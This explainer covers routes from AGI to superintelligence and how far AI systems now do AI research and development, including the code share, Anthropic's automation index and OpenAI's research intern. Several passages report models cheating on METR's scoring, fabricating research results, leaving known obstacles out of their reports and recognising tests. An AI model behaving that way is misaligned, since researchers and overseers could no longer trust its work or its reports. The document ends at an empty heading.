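# From AGI to superintelligence: whether and how general AI systems would hand development over to more capable successors

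## What AGI, superintelligence and a handover of development are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system that outperforms large, well-organised groups of human experts on almost all tasks. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and researchers disagree about how near AGI is.

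AI systems might do much of the work that leads from AGI to superintelligence. Until recently, people did nearly all the research and engineering behind new AI systems. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Those companies aim to automate the rest of the research too. If they succeed, each generation of AI would do more of the work of building the next, while people would do less of it and perhaps make fewer of the decisions.

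### AGI and superintelligence

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the AI company Google DeepMind, use both terms this way in *From AGI to ASI*. Under their definition, an AGI has to match only the median person. The median person cannot debug a large training run, so a system could in principle be an AGI and still be useless as an AI researcher.

Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by comparison with large groups of people, because software is easy to copy. One system may run as millions of instances at once, and it is hard to say whether that makes it one individual or a crowd. Their comparison group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly a whole research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time.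 They fix the technology at 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without a cut-off, the experts could match a superintelligence at anything by building one and having it do the job. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, does not qualify because it is superhuman in only one domain.

Nick Bostrom's older definition, from his 1990s paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, was less demanding. It required only an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. The difference matters for AI development because the leading companies employ thousands of researchers, and a system could outperform the best of them individually without outperforming the whole company.

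Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system is superintelligent when it performs as well alone as it does with a large group of people. They reject it partly because it may set the bar much higher, since people who use AI might still add something long after the AI has overtaken every unaided human organisation. The definition also makes it easy to forget that somebody still has to use the system to produce things people find worthwhile, so even a system that needed no human thinking would not make humans obsolete. Both objections seem right, but the definition does capture whether people still contribute to the research, which is important for a handover. A system could pass the test of ten years and tens of thousands of experts while human colleagues still improved its results.

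Neither definition sets a sharp threshold. Genewein and colleagues use a theoretical measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. They use it to argue that intelligence, defined this way, is a continuum on which AGI and superintelligence lie far apart. They do not measure real systems with it.

Real systems are also hard to classify because their capabilities are uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, calls systems "jagged" when they excel on difficult tests but fail at some basic tasks. Genewein and colleagues mention that OpenAI used AI to generate hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with proofs that a computer can check. Yet Chan, Winter and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's own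 research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

There may be no recognisable day on which AI "reaches AGI". A system counts as an AGI only once it matches the median person on most tasks, including ones it was slow to master, and by then it will be far better than people at many others. Two observers who care about different tasks could date AGI years apart, even when judging the same systems. Superintelligence could be even harder to recognise, because nobody can run a test that needs tens of thousands of experts to work for a decade, and a superintelligence given only mundane tasks would not stand out.

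The date of AGI may matter less for the handover than when AI systems become good at AI research, which could happen earlier. Chan, Winter and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before most other work, partly because it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success.

### How developers make a frontier model

AI R&D is the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. Its main products are frontier models, the most capable models of their time. A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. A training algorithm runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the output, so programmers don't specify what the model should do in each situation.

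*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the research into four activities: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would get better at programming if it were trained on more records of people finding and fixing faults in code. Her idea competes with others for compute (computing power). If her team picks it, somebody has to write the code for an experiment and collect or generate the data. Running the experiment can be as simple as starting a program, but if it is large, somebody has to spread it efficiently over many machines and watch for signs of failure. To analyse the results, the team compares a small model trained on the new data with one trained without it, which helps them decide what to try next.

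An idea that works at small scale may be used to train the full model. Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict a huge body of mostly human-written text. Several rounds of post-training follow. In some, the model learns from examples of instructions and good responses. In others, which use reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives a score, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year these later rounds have begun to use as much compute as general pre-training, and even more. A training run can take three months or more, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

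Staff and outside testers then evaluate the finished model, measuring how it behaves and what it can do, including dangerous things such as writing malicious code. This is a weak point in the process, since good results in tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. Finally, the developer decides whether to deploy the model, to whom, and with which safeguards.

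Companies also make an earlier, less visible deployment decision, because they use models that are good at AI R&D internally first. Such a model can then write code and run experiments for the next model, which makes the next model its successor. A successor is a more capable AI system that an earlier one wholly or partly made. It can be a new model or a modified version of the same one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, counts both cases, an AI system that improves its own files and one that builds something entirely new.

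Developers cannot simply write goals into a model, because training shapes its behaviour. Alignment means that an AI system pursues the goals its makers intended. Developers try to produce it in post-training and check for it in evaluation, with mixed success so far. Today's systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. Aligning a successor is also harder because its makers include an AI system. The successor might pursue the goals that people at the company intended or the goals of the earlier system, and these match only if the earlier system was itself aligned.

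### Handing over work and handing over decisions

A handover is the passing of AI development from people to AI systems. What passes can be the work, the decisions or both.

Coding is the clearest example of work, and some research staff at leading companies now delegate all their coding to AI systems. The researcher with the idea about faults in code would describe the experiment in a few sentences, and an AI system would write the program, gather the records and start the run. She would still choose the idea and judge whether the result justified a change to the full model.

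Choosing which research idea to pursue is one such decision. In some situations, AI systems already predict more accurately than human experts which ideas will succeed. A company that weighs these predictions against its own judgment is using the AI system as an adviser. If it allocates compute to experiments solely according to the system's ranking, it has handed over a decision, even if people still write all the code.

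In practice the boundary can shift unintentionally. Chan, Padarath and colleagues define oversight of AI R&D as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. By that definition, a manager who approves a plan she can no longer follow is not overseeing it. People who stop writing code may also lose the detailed knowledge they would need to spot errors in it, so handing over the work can turn their remaining decisions into a formality. But automation can also improve oversight, because it frees researchers' time, some of which they could spend on checking, and because AI systems leave logs that make their work easier to audit than a person's. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore propose that companies track how researchers spend their time and, separately, how far they use AI in high-stakes decisions.

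### The idea from Turing to the present

The idea that machines might take over is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing argued in a 1951 lecture that once machines could think, they would soon surpass human abilities, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He imagined machines improving their thinking by talking to one another, but did not describe them designing better machines.

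That step came from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) considered a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and that "later machines will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines". He also attached a less often quoted condition, that the machine would have to be docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control.

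Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires the design step to repeat, with a first system building a second and the second building a third. Ord points out that Good left this repetition implicit. Good's premises also don't specify how much better each machine would be or how long it would take to build. A series of ever smaller improvements would fit them as well as the explosion Good thought was beyond question.

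Twenty years later Ray Solomonoff, a physicist by training who worked on theories of machine learning, tried to put numbers on the process in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). His milestones included a machine able to work usefully on its own improvement, one near human level in fields such as mathematics and science, one equal to the whole community of computer scientists, and one many times more capable than that community. He was measuring machines against a research field, much as Genewein and colleagues do. No program of his day had reached the self-improvement milestone. The program Eurisko had succeeded in several problem areas but could not find good problem-solving rules for itself.

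His model has two equations. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and R the yearly spending on machine researchers. Then

dc/dt = R·x  and  d(ln x)/dt = A·c.

As computing gets cheaper, the same spending adds more researchers, and more researchers make the cost of computing fall faster. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, which means that a community of constant size would halve the cost of computing every four years, the rate he assumed for his own time. Together the equations give dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2. The squared term makes c grow fast enough to become infinite at a finite date. If yearly spending is a tenth of the initial cost of duplicating the community in machines, that date is about 11 years after the start.

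Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, and claimed only that growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years seemed very likely. Even this claim rests on the generous assumption that research doesn't get harder as the easy ideas run out. Present-day authors try to represent this effect with a number called the returns to research effort.

Current writers use the idea differently from Good, who started from a machine already superior to every human being. Ord applies the term recursive self-improvement to any loop in which AI systems help make better AI systems, whether people do almost all of the work or AI does all of it, and even if the gains soon fizzle out. Genewein and colleagues treat the loop as one of four routes to superintelligence. Chan, Winter and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of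 AI progress into months or less. They argue from preliminary evidence that one could happen, but they are not certain, as Good was, that it must.

Three questions now matter most. The first is whether the loop of AI systems developing their successors accelerates, or whether harder problems, scarce compute and slow experiments offset the work of the extra AI researchers. The second is whether goals carry over from each system to the next, because a misaligned system that helps train its successor could corrupt that successor and every later one. The third is which decisions people keep, which they hand to AI systems, and who has the authority to decide this.

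## Four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence

Superintelligence could arrive even if no AI system ever designs its successor. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence. The first is scaling, in which developers train larger models with more compute and data. Researchers could also find a new paradigm, a fundamentally different way to build AI. In the third route, many AGIs work together as a group far more capable than any of its members. Only the fourth route, recursive improvement, requires AI systems to help build their own successors.

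### Scaling

Scaling drove most of the past decade's progress, and it is the only route with a record that forecasters can extrapolate. They usually extrapolate effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. An algorithm that gets the same result with half the computation raises effective compute as much as doubling the number of chips.

Genewein and colleagues multiply three growth rates. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year, a trend that has lasted six decades. Spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the past decade. Algorithms have improved so that each year a model needs only about a third of the computation to reach the same performance. Together these give

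1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which they round down to 10. Ten years of tenfold growth would multiply effective compute by 10^10, or ten billion. If developers used all of it to run today's models, they could replace every copy that runs now with more copies than there are people on Earth.

Of the three factors, growth in spending is the least secure. If spending grows 2.5 times a year, a company that spends $1 billion on chips this year would have to spend about $9.5 trillion ten years from now. Progress in algorithms is harder to measure, and estimates range from three to six times a year, but it depends less directly on growing budgets. Genewein and colleagues therefore also calculate that, without growth in spending, better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of a fixed AI workload each year to a quarter or less of what it was the year before. At that rate, a job that costs $1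 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a forum post, uses similar figures to estimate that effective compute would grow tenfold every 1.6 years even if AI investment only kept pace with the economy.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives a lower estimate for the decade. Forethought estimated that training runs could grow about 10,000-fold before they ran into limits such as electricity supply, and assumed that algorithmic progress would slow in step, to a 1,000-fold gain. Multiplied together, these give a ten-million-fold increase, a thousandth of what Genewein and colleagues get. The gap comes from compounding fivefold rather than tenfold yearly growth over ten years. Ten-year projections like these are very sensitive to the yearly rates,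 which nobody knows precisely.

It is also unclear how much intelligence the extra compute would add. If each equal step in capability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, then ten billion times as much gives ten steps. If capability instead grows in proportion to effective compute, then exponential growth in compute produces exponential growth in capability. Genewein and colleagues think either is possible, or anything in between. Ord leans towards the first view, writing in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that scaling brings steady gains only if inputs grow exponentially, which cannot go on forever.

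More compute lets a system search through more possible answers or plans, but blind search rarely finds good ones. The best chess programs are strong because they ignore unpromising lines of play, and somebody had to find the methods for identifying those lines. Even if the best models stopped improving, scaling would make their present abilities very cheap to use. Genewein and colleagues call this prospect "cognitive industrialization" and compare it to the mechanisation of manual work.

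### What extra compute does for a digital mind

A faster computer lets the same AI system think faster, whereas a person benefits from a faster computer but still thinks at the same speed. Today's models can already take in several books in seconds. Developers can also give a system more working memory or move it to a better machine.

Copying may matter even more than speed. A laboratory that needs more human experts has to wait years for them to train, but a developer can copy an AI system exactly, including everything it remembers. Once one copy learns a specialty, the developer can start a thousand others that know it equally well, and stop them when the work is finished without losing anything.

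Copies can also share what they learn. If a thousand copies of a model each practise on different programming tasks, the training algorithm can average the small corrections to their weights and apply the result to all the copies, so each improves from tasks it never attempted. This works only for systems with the same design. Different systems can still exchange records of their experience, but Genewein and colleagues warn that records of what another agent did are not always enough to learn how to act.

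All these advantages grow as computers improve, so the gap between people and AI systems would widen even without new ideas about AI. Digital minds also have disadvantages. Brains may in principle use less energy, because they do not have to compute digitally. And thinking faster does not speed up chemical reactions, so a fast mind would still have to wait for their results.

### New paradigms

In the current paradigm, developers freeze a model's weights after pre-training and post-training. Many researchers doubt that this approach is enough even for AGI, and are working on models that keep learning after release, remember much more and act more reliably over long periods. Genewein and colleagues count these as extensions of the current paradigm. A new paradigm would depart further from current methods, for example by using chips that imitate the brain's electrical spikes, or models that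 learn by acting from the start instead of predicting human text first.

There seems to be plenty of room for such a break. Forethought notes that, by some measures, training a language model takes very roughly 100,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses by adulthood. A method that closed even part of this gap would have the same effect as several years of growth in effective compute, and the gain might come all at once.

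Nobody can forecast whether or when a new paradigm will emerge. Researchers will probably look harder for one if scaling stops improving models, since they have less reason to abandon methods that still work. A new paradigm may also need different hardware or data, in which case forecasts based on today's models would no longer apply.

### Groups of AI systems

Superintelligence might be a property of a group, just as running a modern research institute takes more than one person. Ord quotes Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, predicting a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The members would not have to be geniuses. If individual models stopped improving near human level while computing kept getting cheaper, developers could still run millions of them.

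Such a group could have central leadership. Human companies need layers of managers partly because no chief executive can talk to 50,000 employees, but an AGI could more or less do that. Alternatively, AI systems could trade services in a market. Prices would then determine which system works on what, and no single system would need to understand the whole.

Human groups outperform individuals mainly because their members work in parallel and know different things. Copies of one AGI can easily work in parallel, but it is much less clear that they would differ enough to correct one another's mistakes.

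Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured this with a formula that statisticians use for surveys. A pollster who questions ten members of one family learns less than one who questions ten strangers, because relatives tend to agree. In the same way, N agents whose answers have a correlation of ρ provide only as much independent evidence as

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

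agents would. If ρ is zero, every agent counts fully. If ρ stays fixed above zero, the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, however many agents join. With a correlation of just 0.01, a million copies would count as about 100.

Bertalanič and Fortuna had up to 30 copies of a small language model answer the same question independently, then revise their answers twice after seeing what the others had written. On difficult multiple-choice questions, 30 copies had an effective size of about 1.2. The copies agreed almost completely before the discussion began, so it could hardly reduce their effective size further. On mathematical word problems, copies that only reconsidered their own answers reached an effective size of about 6, while those that saw one another's answers stayed near 1.8. Of the changes Bertalanič and Fortuna tried, only mixing different models in one team got past the ceiling.

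Other studies found limits. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), mixed teams did better than uniform ones, but adding agents to either eventually brought diminishing returns. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li (2026) found that the best size for a team of identical agents depended on the task, and that the burden of coordination could make larger teams perform worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and forms of organisation. Coordination helped less when a single agent was already good at the task, and errors spread more easily when no central agent checked the work.

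These results are a good reason not to count a million copies as a million researchers, but they are weaker evidence about what a large group of AGIs could achieve. Bertalanič and Fortuna mostly used small models and gave every agent the same short question, whereas a company gives its employees different jobs. Copies with different jobs can be useful without disagreeing. Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, already organises its agents more like a company. Its planning agents never write code and its worker agents never plan, so planners do not fill their limited working memory with details, and each worker can concentrate on one narrow piece. Cursor is describing its own product, but the reasoning is plausible.

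### Three kinds of recursive improvement

Genewein and colleagues describe three kinds of recursive improvement, which people usually imagine as an AI system rewriting its own program. They compare each kind to a way humans became more capable.

The first kind is better code and designs, which they liken to genetic evolution. AI systems can improve training algorithms, network designs and chips. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to programs and automatic tests select the best. It has found faster ways to multiply matrices, the operation neural networks perform most. Human genes change over many generations, but an AI system can edit code in minutes, so this kind of improvement could matter much more for AI than genetic evolution has for humans since our species appeared.

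AI systems can also produce better data. Genewein and colleagues compare this to culture, because people today have roughly the same brains as their distant ancestors but inherit far more knowledge. Their main example is AlphaZero, a game-playing system whose neural network suggests promising moves in a position and estimates who is winning. A search procedure uses both to look ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone. AlphaZero plays many games against itself, and training then adjusts the network towards the moves the search found. The next search starts from better suggestions and finds even better moves. AlphaZero went from random play to superhuman chess, shogi and Go in this way, without any change to its design.

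Language models can improve by a similar process. A model reasons about a problem at length, the developer keeps the good answers, and the next model learns to produce them with less reasoning. Genewein and colleagues think this is plausibly happening already. The process works best when answers are easy to check, as in chess, where the rules determine who won. It works less well for research ideas, because no comparable rule determines whether an idea is good.

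The third kind is division of labour. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had spent his days farming and hunting, even with access to every physics book of his time. Similarly, AI agents that specialise might do the same work with less compute. The group could use the saved compute to run more agents, which would allow further specialisation, and so on. Reusing the savings in this way distinguishes the process from assembling a large group once. At present most AI specialists are the same general model with different instructions, and groups of them gain more from working in parallel than from real expertise. Genewein and colleagues do not know whether this will change.

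### Hard cases for the idea of a successor

It is easy to identify a successor when one model helps to train the next, but the other routes produce less obvious cases.

Suppose first that a company runs a million copies of one AGI, each ten times as fast as a person. In 11 days, the copies would put in 300,000 years of labour, as much as 30,000 experts put in over ten years. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions of fast AGIs would amount to a superintelligence, though they ask whether this would hold for most tasks or only for some. The doubt seems justified, because an AGI only has to match the median person, and a million people without training in chip design would not design a good chip, however quickly they worked. The copies would have to learn the necessary specialties and avoid all making the same mistakes. If they managed both across nearly all fields, the group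 would be a superintelligence.

A group of AGI copies might not count as a successor. If people start the copies and organise their work, no AI system has made a more capable one. But if an AGI starts the copies and designs the organisation, the group fits the definition of a successor, even though nobody has changed the weights.

A model that retrains on its own outputs is a clearer case. If the retrained version is more capable, it is a successor, because the definition includes modified versions of the same system. It is a separate version in a way that a student who has learned something is not, because a developer can store the old weights, run both versions side by side, compare their behaviour and go back to the old one if the new one is worse. The word "self-improvement" can obscure the fact that there are two versions. Genewein and colleagues say they use "self" only in a structural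 sense, for a process that acts on itself.

Saved notes are closer to the borderline. A model that writes down how it solved a problem, and looks up the note next time, becomes more useful without any change to its weights. Genewein and colleagues count this as recursive improvement through data. One could call the model with its notes a successor to the model without them, but the label has little practical importance. It matters more that people can read or delete the notes, whereas retraining may change the model's behaviour in ways that are hard to find.

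Finally, a company could be staffed entirely by AGIs. Philosophers such as Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation can be an agent with beliefs and aims that differ from those of its members. Genewein and colleagues apply this idea to automated companies. A company that makes plans and acts on them consistently can reasonably count as one system, especially when we are judging how capable it is. A market of competing AI services might solve equally difficult problems without being an agent.

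But a company can also replace all its AGIs with better models that the old staff trained. The company then continues with a staff made up entirely of successors. Predicting what it will do therefore requires examining both the new models and the organisation they work in, because either could change the company's aims.

### Which routes need a handover

People can scale up AI systems without handing development over to them. They can buy more chips, train a larger model with known methods and decide what to do with it. Human researchers could also discover a new paradigm, although AI systems might help them do so sooner.

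Groups of AGIs take over whatever work people give them, which may not be AI development. For example, an automated company could design medicines while people continued to build all the new AI models. A group contributes to a handover of AI development only if it does AI R&D or its members redesign the group to make it more capable.

Recursive improvement does need a handover, because AI systems must do at least some of the work on their successors. People could still make the decisions, such as choosing research directions and approving every training run. In the fully autonomous version, AI systems would take over both the work and the decisions. Genewein and colleagues expect this version to have the most dramatic effects if it succeeds.

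In practice the routes will probably overlap, because progress on one helps the others. If AI researchers find a way to run models with half the computing power, the developer can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and these may find the next saving sooner. A group of agents can also contribute to better data. Cursor has used its group to write billions of tokens, or fragments of text, as training data. Forethought estimated in early 2025 that the number of AI systems of a given ability that developers could run was growing about 25-fold a year. It attributed this to about 2.5-fold growth in the chips available to run them and a roughly tenfold increase in how many systems each chip could run.

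Developers could use these gains to run fewer but smarter models instead of more copies, and Forethought thinks this would often be better. Human researchers differ only modestly in brain size and years of education, yet in some fields the best are hundreds of times as productive as their colleagues. If the same is true of AIs that do research, a company with a million copies of an AGI would still have a strong reason to build a successor.

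Because there are several routes, progress is also less likely to stop exactly at human level. If individual models stopped improving there, groups of them might still improve, and cheaper computing would allow the groups to grow. Genewein and colleagues think, with little confidence, that AI is more likely either to stall before AGI or to pass fairly smoothly into a weak form of superintelligence. They reach that view without assuming an intelligence explosion, which would make the transition faster.

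## How much of AI development AI systems already do

At the leading AI companies, AI systems now write most of the code and run many of the experiments, while people still choose the research directions and decide what to build and release. Almost all the evidence for this comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic explains in *When AI builds itself* that this is because public benchmarks measure what a model can do, but not how much it speeds up the company that built it, which only the company has the records to measure.

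The companies also choose what to publish, and Chan, Winter and colleagues call the reporting incomplete and uneven. Companies have an incentive to overstate how much they have automated, because a high degree of automation impresses investors. They also have an incentive to understate it, because a high degree can oblige them to adopt stricter safety measures under their own rules.

### Who writes the code

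The best-known figure comes from Anthropic, where AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues. Approved code, also called merged code, has passed review and become part of the company's shared programs, so the figure excludes discarded drafts.

OpenAI and Google have described their use of AI in more general terms. OpenAI says that its staff use AI in practically every part of the company, and that agents that can run code help to train, evaluate and secure future models. Google says that its staff use AI in almost all work that involves programming, technical design or research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". Such statements indicate how many people use AI but not how much it does for them, since a researcher who asks for one suggestion a day counts as a user just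 as much as one who has stopped programming altogether.

Even Anthropic's more precise figure does not measure how much research AI does. AI makes code easier to produce, so companies produce more of it. If a team writes 100 lines a day by hand and agents start adding another 400, AI writes 80% of the code, even though the people write as much as before. The lines also differ in value. Those 400 might be routine tests, while a single changed line in the training algorithm might be the discovery that improves the next model.

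Coding is also only one part of the research. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the effect of speeding up just one part of a process. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose coding takes 40% of a project's time and agents make it ten times as fast. The project then goes only about 1.6 times as fast, and even if the code appeared instantly, the gain would be less than 1.7.

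At Anthropic, human reviewers became the bottleneck as Claude, the company's family of models, produced more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

But the formula can understate the benefit because it assumes that people keep working the same way. When code takes almost no effort to write, a researcher might program and test ten versions of an idea instead of spending a week working out which is the most promising. Whether that speeds up the research depends on how much compute she has for the tests.

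### Research that Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is an attempt to measure research work directly, by sorting it according to how autonomously Claude did it. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" work that it completes autonomously, with people supervising only at a high level. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that the share of work Claude leads rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

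This is a much stricter standard than the share of code Claude writes. If a researcher plans each experiment and tells Claude what to program, Claude may write every line without leading any of the work. The increase therefore suggests that Claude has also begun to make some of the smaller decisions, such as what to try when an experiment fails.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work behind this figure, so any error they share would affect the whole index. A quarter of the work may also be less than a quarter of the progress, because staff probably delegate the easiest and least important projects first. For the same reason, the next 25 percentage points will not necessarily take another five months.

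Anthropic has also compared Claude's judgment with that of its researchers by measuring how often its best model picked a better next step in a research session than the person had. According to gentic.news's summary of the findings, Claude Opus 4.5 did so 51% of the time in November 2025. By April 2026 a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had reached 64%. Choosing the next step is a research decision, but a small one, because somebody has already chosen the problem and the general approach.

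The same summary mentions a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, in which the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview raised their output about fourfold. This is weaker evidence, because people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without help. The estimate also concerns output rather than progress, and four times as many experiments bring four times the progress only if the extra ones are as informative as those the researchers would have run anyway.

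### OpenAI's automated research intern

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) summarises the usage data OpenAI published with the announcement. OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. In June the agents' total effort was still less than the people's, so the ratio had at least tripled by the time of the announcement. More and more researchers run four or more agents at once.

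The agents' effort doesn't measure their results, because an agent that spends a day on a hopeless approach puts in as much effort as one that spends a day solving the problem.

The spending is easier to interpret. By mid-August the median OpenAI researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 worth of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. At the 90th percentile, researchers were using more than $7,000 worth a day, or $1.75 million a year. OpenAI's own costs may be lower than its prices, but it could sell this computing capacity or use it for training, so it evidently thinks the agents are worth a great deal.

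In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter also reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. Agents may have caused much of this increase. But OpenAI notes that researchers also had more compute over the same period, which would probably have led them to run more experiments even without agents.

OpenAI sorted the agents' research activity into six phases, using a framework from the research organisation Epoch AI: choosing directions, designing approaches, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating findings. Agent use grew across these phases between January and August 2026, and agents took over some troubleshooting from internal support teams, but they still rarely did high-level planning.

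### Time horizons and their limits

Outside tests don't rely on companies' reports about themselves, but they measure what AI can do rather than how much work it does. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the most widely used test. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

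To do this, METR needs a set of software tasks and the time that skilled people take for each. It has the model attempt the tasks and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs for the task and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

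In 2023 the best AI systems could complete only AI R&D tasks that take people seconds, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues, while today's best systems can complete tasks that take experts hours to days.

METR can no longer measure the best models precisely. It estimated that h was "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which was about the most it could measure without new tasks. To estimate h, METR needs some tasks at which the model usually succeeds and some at which it usually fails. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the curve reaches 50% at a length beyond them, and the estimate depends heavily on a few results and on the assumed shape of the curve.

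Cheating makes this worse. A model cheats when it gets the scoring program to record a success without doing the task as intended. METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports what this did to the result:

| How METR counts the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
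| As failures (its standard rule) | about 11.3 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours |

The confidence interval around the middle estimate ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. None of the rules for scoring cheating attempts is clearly right. Counting an attempt as a success credits the model with work it did not do, but counting it as a failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly.

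Cheating is a problem in real research as well as in tests. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had sometimes fabricated research results. A fabricated result can do more harm than a failed experiment, since researchers may spend weeks building on it before they notice. They therefore have to check the agents' work, which uses up some of the time the agents saved.

Despite the uncertainty, METR judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and R&D work, and that it did not enable fully automated AI R&D.

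### From set tasks to open-ended research

A model with a long time horizon may still be unable to do a researcher's job. The tests that measure time horizons use tasks with a clear goal and a way to check the answer, but much of the difficulty in research is finding a question worth answering and recognising a good answer to it.

CORE-Bench tests something closer to research. A model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to rerun everything and confirm that the results match. Anthropic reports that success rates were about 20% in 2024 and that fifteen months later AI systems had saturated the benchmark, leaving little room for improvement. Much original research requires reproducing results, but in these tasks other researchers have already had the idea, chosen the experiment and established that it works.

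Chan, Winter and colleagues describe one early demonstration in which an automated system generated ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper on its own. The paper passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. This shows that the whole sequence is possible, but not how often such a system succeeds or whether anybody would build on its findings. Workshops also usually accept more preliminary work than the main conference does.

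### What OpenAI's "High" rating means

OpenAI also rates how much each new model could speed up AI research. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024.

"Critical" means fully automated AI R&D. A model qualifies if it is a superhuman research scientist. It also qualifies if it brings about a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 model, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, and the company would have to keep up this pace for several months.

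According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the GPT-5.6 family in July 2026, none of the family's three models reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement. On 17 November, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI rates Astra as High and Sol as below the threshold, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the same ratings.

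Astra is the first High model that OpenAI has deployed externally. An internal model may well have reached High earlier, because companies use their models for research before they release them.

The rating also sets a different kind of standard from the research intern announcement. An intern has to be able to complete certain tasks, whereas a High model has to make a large enough difference to the researchers' work as a whole. This may be why OpenAI could announce its intern in September although it had not yet released a High model.

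The High rating is relative to 2024, so it covers all the gains from two years of better models and does not mean that research is accelerating from one model to the next. It is also far below Critical, which requires research to go five times as fast. By Amdahl's law, research would reach exactly that pace if AI did 80% of the work instantly and the other 20% took as long as before. Faster coding alone could achieve this only if coding had previously taken up at least 80% of the time.

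Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews such documents closely, was not surprised by the rating and credited OpenAI for admitting it. He also lists findings that make the models harder to assess. Both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from reports on their work, so a task that looks finished may not be. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which may change how it behaves.

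### What remains in human hands

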